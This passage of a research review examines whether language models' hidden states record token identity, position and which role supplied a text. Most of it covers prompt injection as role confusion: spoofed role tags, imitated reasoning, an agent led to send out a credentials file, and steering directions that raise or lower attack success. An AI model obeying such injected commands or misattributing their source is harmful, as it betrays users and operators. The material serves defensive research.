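Role tags consist of tokens, so a method that recovers the whole prompt exactly also recovers the tags. If "delete the file" was inside tool tags, the reconstruction shows that the prompt attributed those words to a tool. But it can't reveal the actual source if the tags misstate it or leave it out.

An approximate reconstruction is less reliable, even for identifying the declared source, because one wrong token can change the role of a whole passage. Dong, Meng and colleagues reconstructed a medical prompt almost completely, but one of the errors was a start-of-text marker in the middle of a sentence. A similar error could add or remove a role tag. This would barely lower token accuracy, since a tag may be only a few tokens in a prompt of thousands.

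## How long do a token's identity and position stay readable?

A search that uses a model's weights and the states at all positions can recover a prompt even from the last layer. Linear probes test only whether a simple classifier can read a token or its position from a single state. Probes for identity are usually accurate in the first layers and less accurate in the middle of the network. At the last token of a name or a long word, their accuracy can fall sharply within a few layers. The accuracy of probes for position depends mostly on how the model encodes word order.

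### Token erasure

Tokenizers split uncommon words into pieces that mean little on their own. Llama 2's tokenizer cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Because of the causal mask, of a word's pieces, only the last has a state that can draw on the whole word. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested whether that state also encodes the individual pieces. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the token at the probed position, each of the three before it and the one after it, with a separate probe for each layer and target. The training data was 428,000 tokens of mixed text.

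They then tested the probes on statements of fact that the models completed correctly, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica" (5,063 statements for Llama 2 and 5,495 for Llama 3). At the last token of a subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped steeply in the early layers, both for "Wars" and for the tokens before it. Other tokens showed no comparable drop. The last tokens of ordinary multi-token words in Wikipedia showed a similar pattern to the last tokens of subjects. When a subject was a single token, the probes could almost always identify the token before it, so the drop seems to come from joining several tokens into one unit.

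Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and write that the states "forget" the tokens, but their results show only that linear probes can no longer recover them. Each probe used one set of weights for all tokens, and its training text contained on average about 13 tokens per vocabulary entry for Llama 2 and 3 for Llama 3. If a model encodes the end of a name differently from other tokens, such a probe will fail there even if the state still determines the token. Feucht and colleagues did check that names weren't rarer than other sequences in the training text, but names could still be encoded differently.

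A state could plausibly encode token identity in a different form. For example, a state that represents the film series Star Wars implies both tokens, but recovering them requires a table from titles to tokens, which a linear map can hardly learn from a few examples. The searches by Nikolaou and colleagues and by Słowikowski and Majewski don't need such a table because they test candidate tokens against the model.

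Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how the last piece of a split word takes in information from the earlier pieces. They chose words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them artificially, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". Near the top of the network, they compared the state at the last piece with the state of the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

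They then copied single components from successful runs into failed ones. When two words shared their last piece, copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap. When they shared their first piece, copying that output had almost no effect, but copying the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward step combines it with the local token. In twelve models, this process was concentrated in the first 6% to 30% of layers, consistent with where Feucht and colleagues saw the drop.

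A perfect merger would leave no sign in the state of whether the word had arrived as one token or two. The successful splits averaged a similarity of about 0.95. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity are still 0.32 of their length apart, so even a good merger leaves a clear difference between the two inputs.

### Identity from layer to layer

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes started at 80% to 100% accuracy and became less accurate with depth, though the drop was smaller in large decoder-only models. Probes for grammatical features such as tense and number stayed at least 90% accurate across layers. In the middle layers, probes identified the base form in roughly 60% to 90% of cases from the residual stream but only 20% to 40% from the output of attention. We'd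 expect this if the residual connection carries a word's identity forward while attention adds context.

The probes did about as well on a control task with random labels, so their selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that the high scores reflect surface correlations. That matters for claims about how a model organizes its vocabulary, but not much for whether a token's identity is readable, since a high control score suggests that the probe can recognize the word.

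The readability of a token's identity sometimes falls and rises across layers instead of declining steadily. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map at each layer from the hidden state to the input embeddings and scored every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models, accuracy started high, fell to a low around mid-depth, partly recovered and then fell again near the end.

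The recovery is good evidence that the dip was not a loss of information. With a causal mask, earlier positions can't contain the token at position t, and position t can't attend to later ones. Attention can therefore add at most a guess about the token based on the preceding text. If the token becomes easier to read again at a deeper layer, its identity must have stayed in the state at t, except for whatever could be guessed from the preceding text.

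Another test by Rizwan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared a sentence's states with those of a paraphrase and those of a sentence that used similar words but meant something else. The middle depths, where the probes read tokens worst, were also where the similarly worded sentence was most often closer to the original than the paraphrase was. Wording was therefore still shaping the states at those depths.

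Later positions in a model receive information from earlier ones through cached keys and values, not through a probe on hidden states. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) fits a linear map from these cached vectors to the input embeddings and picks the nearest token in the entire vocabulary. This finds the right token at least 20% of the time at the worst layer and typically 50% to 80% of the time, again with lower accuracy in the middle layers. The task is much harder than the BERT test, which had a 93% success rate but only required choosing among the tokens of one short text.

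### Telling similar tokens apart

An average over the vocabulary can hide confusion between closely related words. In *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity*, Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to distinguish "is", "are", "was" and "were", using 1,668 occurrences of each. They compared a standard Llama-style model of about a billion parameters with their own variant, LIMe, in which each attention head can also use keys and values from all earlier layers.

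In the later layers, the classifiers separated the four words almost perfectly from LIMe's value vectors and much less well from the standard model's. LIMe's hidden states didn't show the same advantage and were sometimes harder to separate than the standard model's. Gerasimov and colleagues limit their claim to the value vectors. A value vector is a linear projection of the normalized state, so it can drop a difference that the state keeps. A position that attends to "was" in a late layer may then receive little that distinguishes "was" from "were", unless an earlier layer has already passed the difference on.

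This could cause errors where small differences matter. On arithmetic problems with six numbers, a four-layer LIMe model got 71.6% right, compared with 41.3% for a standard one. But LIMe also lets heads reuse earlier intermediate results, so the gain may not come from better separation of similar tokens.

### How position enters the states

In an absolute encoding such as BERT's, the position vectors may be learned or follow fixed sine and cosine waves. Either way, position is in the state from the start, just as the token is. A rotary encoding leaves the state alone and rotates only the queries and keys. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, the match between a query at m and a key at n is

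⟨R(m)q, R(n)k⟩ = qᵀR(n − m)k.

Suppose each position adds 10 degrees of rotation. (Real models rotate many pairs of coordinates at different speeds.) A query at position 5 turns by 50 degrees and a key at position 3 by 30, a difference of 20. At positions 105 and 103 the difference is also 20 degrees. The rotation's effect on the match therefore depends only on how far apart the two tokens are, not on where they are in the text.

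The causal mask can reveal position instead. If a start marker has the value 1, every other token has the value 0, and a head attends equally to every token the mask allows, then the head outputs 1/t at position t, which determines t. Neighbouring values get closer together as the text goes on, so position becomes harder to read. Without a distinct token such as the start marker, the mask doesn't reveal position, so a rotary model has the same state at every position of a text that only repeats one token.

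Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with no position encoding. At 1.3 billion parameters, the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 13.10, against 13.05 with learned absolute encodings. They also trained small nonlinear probes to predict a token's position among 1,024. The model without encodings had no position information in its first layer but acquired it within four layers, and by the middle of the network the probes did about as well as on the model with learned encodings. As in the example, the probes were more precise near the start of the text.

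Haviv and colleagues suggest that the model in effect counts the tokens it can attend to. In support of this, they found that leaving out position encodings raised perplexity from about 4 to 147 in a model trained without a causal mask. In all their models with a causal mask, whatever the encoding, position became harder to read again in the final layers.

### Absolute position in rotary models

Most current models combine a causal mask with rotary encodings. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much absolute position affects attention in three of these models. For each head, they first predicted the attention scores from the distance between two tokens, then added the tokens' absolute positions as predictors. They use "leakage" to mean the gain in explained variance. It averaged only 1.4% to 1.8%, mostly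 at the very beginning of the text.

They then removed the causal mask, without retraining, and measured the leakage again. They attribute the drop in leakage to the mask and the remaining leakage to position information in the residual stream. The table gives the residual stream's share.

| Model | Mean leakage | Share over all positions | Share at the first five positions | Share averaged over layers |
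|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.4% | 35% | 39% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.8% | 12% | 51% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5% | 9% | 20% | 21% |

The shares in the last column are higher than the first set, apparently because they are simple averages over seven ranges of positions, even though the first range covers only five tokens. Averaging the published figures for the seven ranges gives 61%, 65% and 20%. In the Llama family, the share over all positions rises from 18% at 1 billion parameters to 35% at 3 billion and 36% at 8 billion, while total leakage barely changes.

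The split is only approximate. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the mask increased the leakage at positions 5 to 49, so the mask's share there would be negative. The two parts also aren't separate routes. The mask makes attention weights depend on position because softmax divides by a sum with more terms later in the text. But Ruscio and colleagues define leakage on the scores before softmax, so this effect can change those scores only through the states that earlier layers produced.

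The start marker is one source of the residual part. In Llama and Mistral, it comes first and can attend only to itself, so its state is the same for every prompt and can serve as a fixed reference point. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the marker's embedding with that of a random token in Llama 3.2 3B, the residual part at the first five positions fell by 40%.

### Position in encoders

Encoders such as BERT have no causal mask, so their information about token position comes only from the position encoding. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained six-layer encoders with different position encodings and fitted linear probes to predict a token's position in a 512-token text. The table gives R², the share of the variation in position that the probes explained.

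| Encoding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Learned relative | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Rotary | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

An R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 15 tokens, and an R² of 0.24 to about 129, hardly better than the 148 from always guessing the middle. For the absolute encoding at the last layer, the paper's table gives 0.24 but its text gives 0.34. The table is probably right, because a similar probe for sentence number stayed within 0.05 of the position probe at every other layer and scored 0.23 at the last. Either way, a linear probe can't read most of the position information at that layer.

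Lequeu and colleagues attribute the late drop to the training objective, which is to predict hidden words. To test this, they built an encoder that reserves 48 of its 768 numbers for position. Position became much harder to read in the last layer when the word predictor used all 768 numbers, but not when it used only the other 720. This supports their explanation, although in the second case the training objective didn't depend on the last layer's 48 position numbers.

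The rotary encoder's low scores don't carry over to rotary chat models, which have a causal mask. Linear probes can also miss position information that a nonlinear probe, like the one Haviv and colleagues used, would detect.

### Binding a token to its place

Reading a token and a position from the same state doesn't yet tell us which token stood where. If a state simply added up the vectors for cat, dog, first and second, "cat dog" and "dog cat" would give the same sum. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe a way around this. They pair each item, or filler, with a slot in a structure, multiply the two vectors and add up the results:

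h = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ.

Here f ⊗ r is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r. (Zhang and McCoy call the slots roles, but they have nothing to do with the roles in a chat.)

Let cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1). For "cat dog", cat ⊗ first has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and dog ⊗ second has the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). Their sum has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). For "dog cat", the sum has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). The two sums differ, so the state now records the order.

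To find the first token, we multiply each row of the sum by (½, ½), which gives 1 for the slot "first" and 0 for "second". For "cat dog", the result is (1, 0), or cat. Multiplying by (½, −½) gives (0, 1), or dog. Recovery is exact only if no slot vector is a combination of the others, which limits the number of slots. With 64 numbers per token vector, a state of 4,096 numbers has room for 64 slots, far fewer than the positions in a long prompt.

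Zhang and McCoy tested the formula on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six numbers. They replaced each network's internal state with an approximation built from the formula, and the output was still correct 99.97% of the time. In some of these networks, linear probes couldn't reliably read the number at certain positions, even though the network could use it.

For language models, they used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." The formula explained more than 60% of the variation in the state at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and gpt-oss-20b. They also used it to change the subject inside the models. This had almost exactly the same effect on the answers as copying in a state from a real sentence with the new subject. But the subject was always in the same position, so the experiment doesn't show whether the slots represent grammar or position.

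### Position and source

Even a perfect record of a token's position wouldn't reveal who supplied it. If a system prompt takes up the first 200 tokens and the user's message comes next, token 250 is the user's, but adding 100 tokens to the system prompt would make token 250 the operator's. In a long conversation, user messages and tool outputs alternate and vary in length. The declared source depends on the last opening tag before the token, so a reader would also need to know where every tag is. It would need exact positions, because an error of one token can put a word on the wrong side of a boundary.

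A token's position affects its influence. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the causal mask gives earlier tokens more influence with each layer, which counteracts the tendency of rotary encodings to favour nearby ones. A system prompt benefits from coming first, as any other text in that position would. Because system text usually comes first when it is present, a model may also learn to treat early text as system text, whoever wrote it.

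## Does a model's internal state record who supplied a piece of text?

Role tags leave a trace in a model's hidden states, but wording usually has a stronger effect on which role a token appears to have. This is the main finding of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, in which Ye and colleagues trained linear probes to read a token's role from its hidden state. In gpt-oss-20b, the probes scored text in the style of the model's reasoning as reasoning, even inside user tags.

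Ye and colleagues go further and write that the role boundary "does not exist in latent space". Taken literally, this claim conflicts with the injectivity theorem, under which prompts that differ only in their tags almost certainly have different hidden states. The open questions are whether a simple probe can extract the tag from those states and whether the tag affects the model's output.

### How the role probes work

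For each model, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from web-based training corpora. They wrapped each passage five times, once in the tags of each role: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained one linear probe per layer on the resulting 1,250 sequences. Each probe gives every token a probability for each role. A token's user score, which Ye and colleagues call Userness, is its probability for the user role, and the other four scores work the same way.

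Ye and colleagues left the states at the tags out of the training data. They also added random filler to put all the roles at comparable positions, because in many chat templates reasoning comes before the final answer within the assistant's turn.

Copies of a passage differ only in their tags, so the probe can only learn how tags affect the tokens after them. In other text, though, it may still respond to more than the tags. Ye and colleagues accept a probe only if it also recognizes roles in real conversations. Tags and wording usually indicate the same role there, so a probe that responds to both can pass as easily as one that responds only to tags.

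### Wording against tags

The first test used a two-turn conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, including the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues ran it with the correct tags, without tags, and with all the text inside one pair of user tags. The table gives the average scores at the middle layer.

| Style of the text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
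| Reasoning | reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant | assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User | user | 74% | 75% | 82% |

A probe that responded only to tags should have lost track of the roles without them. Ye and colleagues conclude that reasoning tags and reasoning-like wording move the model's internal state in the same direction, and that wording moves it further.

They then used 200 real conversations and four models, and put each whole conversation inside tool tags, which imitates an indirect prompt injection. The table shows the scores of the user-style text.

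| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in user tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

If the tags determined the scores, user-style text inside tool tags would have a user score near zero and a tool score near 100%. The tags affected assistant-style text even less, with assistant scores of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. Still, tool tags raised the tool score of user-style text by 6 to 15 percentage points in every model, so the probes pick up some of the tags' effect.

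The comparison also changes how far tokens are from their tag. The correctly tagged version has an opening tag for each message, while the other has a single tag at the start of the whole conversation, so most of its tokens are further from the tag. That distance could weaken the tag's effect whatever its wording. The test is still realistic, because web pages do arrive with a single opening tag.

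Ye and colleagues also traced the scores through all the layers. Scores for text in tool tags stay close to those for text with correct tags, and scores for text without tags often lie in between. This fits their description of tags as weak offsets to style better than their claim that the tag's influence vanishes as the model processes the text. If the influence had vanished, the three conditions would have no consistent order.

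For the system role, position matters more than the tag or the wording, at least in gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at token 100. The probe gave untagged text at the start a system score near 100%, and the score fell steadily with position. The tagged system prompt scored only about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. Every role occupied the same positions in the probe's training data, so the probe can't have learned this pattern there, and the pattern reflects how the model treats early text. This may help explain why long system prompts lose priority toward their end.

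### A tag signal the probes could miss

Even if wording dominates the direction a probe has learned, the tag may be readable in another direction. Suppose a state has two coordinates,

h = (3s + t, t),

where t is +1 for user tags and −1 for tool tags, and s is +1 for user-like wording, −1 for tool-like wording and 0 for neutral text. In neutral text, both coordinates equal t, so a regularized probe gives them equal weight, and its score is 3s + 2t. In correctly tagged conversations, the score is 5 or −5, and the probe is always right. For user-like text in tool tags, it is 3 − 2 = 1, and the probe answers "user". Yet the second coordinate is −1, which gives the tag correctly. A probe trained on every combination of tag and wording would learn to rely on that coordinate.

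Nobody seems to have published such a probe for real role tags, but two experiments from October 2026 come close. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) varied role and format independently, presenting the same command either as a request to execute or as a note to summarize, with or without quotation marks. The strictest test reversed the pairing of role and quotation marks used in training. The probes still ranked a random instruction above a random piece of data about 92% of the time in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier that used only length, punctuation and similar features scored 51%, where chance is 50%.

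However, both versions of the prompt were user messages, and the words before the command determined its role. The result shows that a model's state distinguishes a command the model should carry out from one it should process as data, but not that the state records which tag enclosed the command.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) trained probes on conversations made of random tokens, which removed style from the training data. They built the probes to detect attacks, and the probes work because they score the attacker's text as something other than tool output, even when it is inside tool tags. So the probes respond to the imitation rather than the tag, although they were trained without any writing style. But random tokens correspond to s = 0 in the toy example, so these probes could miss a separate tag signal for the same reason.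 The attacks also imitated the tags themselves, not just a user's wording.

Both kinds of role probe also read states only at content tokens, but a later position could attend directly to the tag and compute which words the tag covers.

### Why models might learn the wrong cue

Edelman and colleagues show that correct role tracking needs very little machinery. A model only has to find the special token that marks the start of the latest message and read the role named after it. They construct a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer that does this:

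1. At each position, the first head looks at the preceding token and records whether it is a real start marker or an imitation in ordinary text.
2. The second head attends to the most recent "user" or "tool" that follows an accepted marker, and reads off the role.

A parameter η between 0 and 1 sets how much an imitation counts. With η = 0, the model always identifies the true role of the last user or tool message, whatever an attacker writes inside it, while with η = 1 an imitation works as well as a real marker. In a conversation without imitations, every value of η gives exactly the same hidden states and the same role, so training on ordinary conversations does not favor the safe value, η = 0.

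This is the same problem as in Jacobsen and colleagues' pixel experiment. Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on artificial conversations to see which cue they would learn. After ordinary instruction training, the models relied on content, so tool messages with user-like tokens misled them. Further training on examples of that attack made the models rely on structure instead, and they failed on imitated markers, which they had previously resisted.

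Large models can mistake the source of a text because of its content or because of imitated role markers, and which cue misleads them more differs between models. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a short snippet from a conversation came from a tool result. In one version, the tool message contained text copied from other roles. In another, all the messages were random web text, and only imitated markers suggested the wrong role. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never failed on misleading content but failed on imitated markers, while GPT-5.4 failed more often on misleading content. Qwen3.5-27B failed completely on both, and training it against one kind of attack hardly helped against the other.

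When an attack combined both cues, models often obeyed it as readily as they obeyed a real user. On office tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the attacker's tasks when the user requested them and 29.7% when they arrived in a spoofed tool result. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. These results depend on a permissive setup that let attackers insert any ordinary text unaltered. With AgentDojo's default output format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5.

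### Does role confusion cause injections to succeed?

Ye and colleagues argue that injections succeed because the model represents the injected text as coming from a trusted role. In their main test, they made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a file of credentials while it summarized a web page. They kept the hidden command the same and surrounded it with text from 212 templates, which attributed the command to different sources or to none. When they sorted the attempts by the command's user score, the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

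Templates that attribute the command to a user might simply be better attacks, so Ye and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression that controls for the declared role. The coefficient of the user score is 6.01 (standard error 1.30), so for two templates that declare the same role, a user score higher by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8.

A second test used injected text that imitates a model's reasoning. Rewording this text in ordinary language while keeping the same argument cut its average success rate across six models from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the rewording lowered the text's reasoning score from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%, less than the imitation before rewording. The injected text succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest reasoning scores and 90% of the time in the group with the highest.

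In both tests, the scores predict success, but the wording could affect the score and the model's obedience separately. To test this, Mogford, a security tester, replicated the main results on gpt-oss-20b and then changed the hidden states directly, using 16 harmful requests. Adding the probe's reasoning direction to the states raised the reasoning score but hardly changed the success rate. However, a control direction built from the difference between successful and refused attempts also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak for the result to count against Ye and colleagues.

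Mogford next replaced the states of the imitated reasoning with those of the reworded version. The success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. Mogford had two other reasons to doubt that the role score reflects the cause of success. First, about 95% of the difference between the original and reworded states lay outside the probe's role directions. This is weak evidence, since a small component of a state can still be what matters. Second, the score no longer predicted success among texts of the same style. This is stronger evidence, but 16 requests are too few to settle the question.

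Ye, who comments online as charlescye, replied that the probe's direction measures a downstream effect of role confusion and was never meant to be its cause. Early steering results had looked good but weren't robust. Ye's causal argument is based on the experiment with the web pages, which kept the command fixed and varied only the template. Ye argues that obedience can't affect the score, because the score comes first. Anything that affected both the score and obedience would have to vary with real role tags and respond to false declarations, and Ye thinks that could only be the perceived role or a part of it. Ye accepts that the experiment with reworded reasoning is less clear, because rewording changes many things at once.

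This argument assumes that a template can affect obedience only through the perceived role. A template could also make a command look more urgent, more like a quotation, or more like a known attack. Some of these changes might also shift the user score. Whether they count as part of the role depends on how broadly we define "role".

A follow-up experiment in July 2026 provided the missing direct evidence. It compared gpt-oss-20b's states at the same injected command after a false user declaration and after a false tool declaration, and used the average difference as a steering direction. Adding this direction at layer 11 to commands declared as tool output raised the attack success rate from almost zero to nearly 80%, a much larger effect than that of a random direction. Subtracting it from commands declared as user text lowered the rate to almost zero. The experiment made 50 attempts at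 each steering strength.

Changing the model's state, without changing the text, can make it obey or ignore the same command. This is good evidence that obedience depends on whatever the declarations change in the state. But the direction contains everything that differs between the two declarations, which may include more than perceived role. It also comes from false declarations in plain text, so it doesn't show how much influence the real tags have. The experiment didn't cover imitated reasoning.

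Yu and colleagues' interventions suggest that no single role direction controls behaviour everywhere. They weakened the direction that separated instructions from data in their prompts while agents were under attack in AgentDojo's Slack environment, and the attacks' success rate stayed near its baseline of 34.6%. Using a direction derived from the difference between hijacked and resistant runs in the same environment lowered the rate to 21.2%, but such directions worked poorly in other environments. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar result for conflicts between system and user instructions. Linear probes predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 93% to 97% in three models. But in the two models used for replication, a probe trained at the end of the system prompt was close to chance at other positions.

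Real role tags affect models' behaviour in at least some cases. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) presented models with the same false statement, such as a wrong multiplication, under different role tags. The models explicitly flagged the error more often under some tags than others.

### Did the answer come from a document or from memory?

A model can also keep information about a text's origin when no tag marks it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. If the document says that the capital of France is Paris, the models answer "Paris" and name the document as the source. If the document is about snow, they give the same answer but attribute it to their own knowledge.

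To find out what these reports depend on, Afendulev and colleagues changed each model's cached keys and values after it had answered but before it read the question about the source. The first two rows of the table cover all four models, and the last two cover the two smaller ones.

| Change to the cache | Source reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove or replace the document | 0% |
| Swap in the question and answer from a run with a different source | 100% |
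| Same swap, but keep the original component along fitted directions | 0% to 1.1% |
| Swap only the component along those directions | 97.9% to 100% |

The models didn't base their reports on the replacement document, even though they could still quote it. In the swaps, the words of the question and answer were identical in both runs. Only their cached keys and values differed, because the model had read a different document before them. The information about the source therefore reached the question and answer through attention, so mixing created this record of origin rather than destroying it.

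Afendulev and colleagues also applied the same kind of direction while the model was answering. This switched 51% to 85% of answers between the document's version of a fact and the model's own, against the instructions in the prompt.

The experiments included only runs in which the answer and the original report were as expected, so they don't measure how accurate such reports are in general. They also don't distinguish a record that the document was relevant from a record that the model used it. A document that supports an answer may come from an attacker, so even an accurate report wouldn't establish that the source was trustworthy.

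An attacker can also influence what a model reports about roles. When Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent each part of a conversation, the models misattributed exactly the injected passages that had misled them. After the attacker added an instruction about how to answer such questions, Gemma 4 31B misattributed almost none of the passages and Qwen3.5-27B only 25%. The reports became more accurate only because the models were following the attacker's instruction.

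### Can a model recognize its own output?

Developers and researchers sometimes insert text into the assistant's turn and let the model continue from there, which is known as prefilling. The hidden states can't directly record whether the model generated this text or someone inserted it, because identical tokens give identical states, apart from small rounding differences.

A model can still judge whether it would have been likely to write the text. The state before each token determines the probability the model gave that token, and a long series of improbable tokens suggests that someone else wrote them. Wang and Mahajan (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by inserting answers that contradicted a model's usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of them and never wrongly flagged its own text. Differences in style mainly affected whether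 models flagged the text as foreign, while differences in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer, which they often did without mentioning the insertion.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed results from earlier research on self-recognition. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to tell their own writing from that of people and other models. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability, and the models they tested instead chose the answer they rated best.

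*Emergent Introspective Awareness* also reports an experiment that changed Claude's internal states but not the text. According to Afendulev and colleagues, adding a concept to the states before an inserted word made Claude more likely to accept that word as intentional. Claude's judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier states, not just the visible words. This fits the probability explanation, since the added concept presumably made the inserted word seem more natural.

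Researchers who ask a model whether it wrote a piece of text have to rule out simpler cues. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), which concludes that chat-trained models recognize their own generations, told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response, and instructed it to look for unusual phrasing and abrupt changes in style. The model could have answered correctly from the text alone, without any internal record of who supplied it.

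Tags can supply the missing information when they differ. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) compared the model's own messages with messages in external roles in 25 models. In some, certain coordinates of the hidden states marked a message as the model's own, and copying those coordinates into a user message made the model claim the message as its own. The effect didn't depend on the extra formatting that some templates add to assistant messages. Twelve models had no such marker. Where the marker exists, the hidden state records the declared role and the model can use it, but the marker reflects the tag rather than the true author.

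Recognizing reasoning by its wording gives a model limited protection against imitations. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, write that the leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning. The models seem to do this by discounting reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, rather than by detecting that it is inside user or tool tags. Ye suspects they learned this from training against attacks, but the evidence is anecdotal. If this account is right, a closer imitation could still succeed, and a model might also disregard valid reasoning of its own.

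## Is there a proof that trusted and untrusted text cannot be told apart?

When a model mistakes a tool's text for a user's, the cause could be its training or the transformer architecture. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, blame the architecture. They present a theorem that perfect protection against prompt injection is impossible in an ordinary transformer, partly because a text's source can't be perfectly recovered from the hidden states. But they assume this about hidden states instead of proving it, and the assumption fails in exact arithmetic if outsiders can't forge role tags. A weaker conclusion does hold, which is that training alone can't guarantee that a model will respect the difference between sources.

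### The property in the theorem

Pant and colleagues divide a prompt into a trusted prefix s from the developer and untrusted content u. Some of the model's outputs are control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. The theorem concerns a property they call semantic-faithful control:

u ≡ u′ implies C(s, u) = C(s, u′).

Here C is the probability distribution over control decisions, and u ≡ u′ means that the untrusted inputs u and u′ have the same meaning for the task. If a model refuses a request in plain English, it must also refuse the same request written in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) or with a string of nonsense attached.

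This is a strange definition of safety from prompt injection, because a model that obeys every injected command, however the attacker encodes it, would satisfy it. A model would violate the definition if it answered a harmless question in English but refused it in base64, although the refusal may do no harm. The definition also compares untrusted inputs only with each other, so a model could satisfy it without working out who wrote what.

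The proof combines three premises: there is a limit on how well a reader can recover the source of the text, attention carries untrusted content into control decisions, and training has limited coverage. It does not apply to models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders or block attention from untrusted positions, or to systems in which outside code makes the control decisions.

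### Total variation and the best possible error

A token's embedding is the same whoever supplied it. To measure how well a reader can identify the source from a vector, Pant and colleagues use total variation. If P is the distribution of vectors from trusted text and Q the distribution from untrusted text, then

TV = max over A of [P(A) − Q(A)],

where A can be any set of vectors. Suppose a reader answers "trusted" for vectors in A and "untrusted" for all others, and both sources are equally common. The reader is wrong with probability ½(1 − P(A)) + ½Q(A). The best choice of A makes P(A) − Q(A) as large as possible, which gives the lowest possible error:

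P_e = (1 − TV)/2.

For example, if the best A contains 95% of trusted vectors and 5% of untrusted ones, total variation is 0.9 and the best reader is wrong 5% of the time. If total variation is 0, the reader can only guess. The error is zero only if total variation is 1, meaning the two distributions don't overlap.

Pant and colleagues compared the vocabulary of published and leaked system prompts with that of 50,000 user messages from a chat dataset. The last column of the table is our own calculation from their figures. It gives 1 − TV, which is the amount of probability the two distributions share.

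| Tokenizer | Instruction vocabulary that also occurs in user data | Shared probability | Lowest error from one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 82.3% | 54.7% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 | 65.7% | 51.7% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 | 61.5% | 51.9% | 26% |

The proof uses the first percentage as the share of the instruction vocabulary available to an attacker. That is too low, since an attacker can type any ordinary word, whether or not other users do. But a single shared token makes it impossible to recover the text's origin perfectly from embeddings, so this part of the proof is sound. It applies only before the first layer, when attention hasn't brought in any information about role tags.

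### Why hidden states need not overlap

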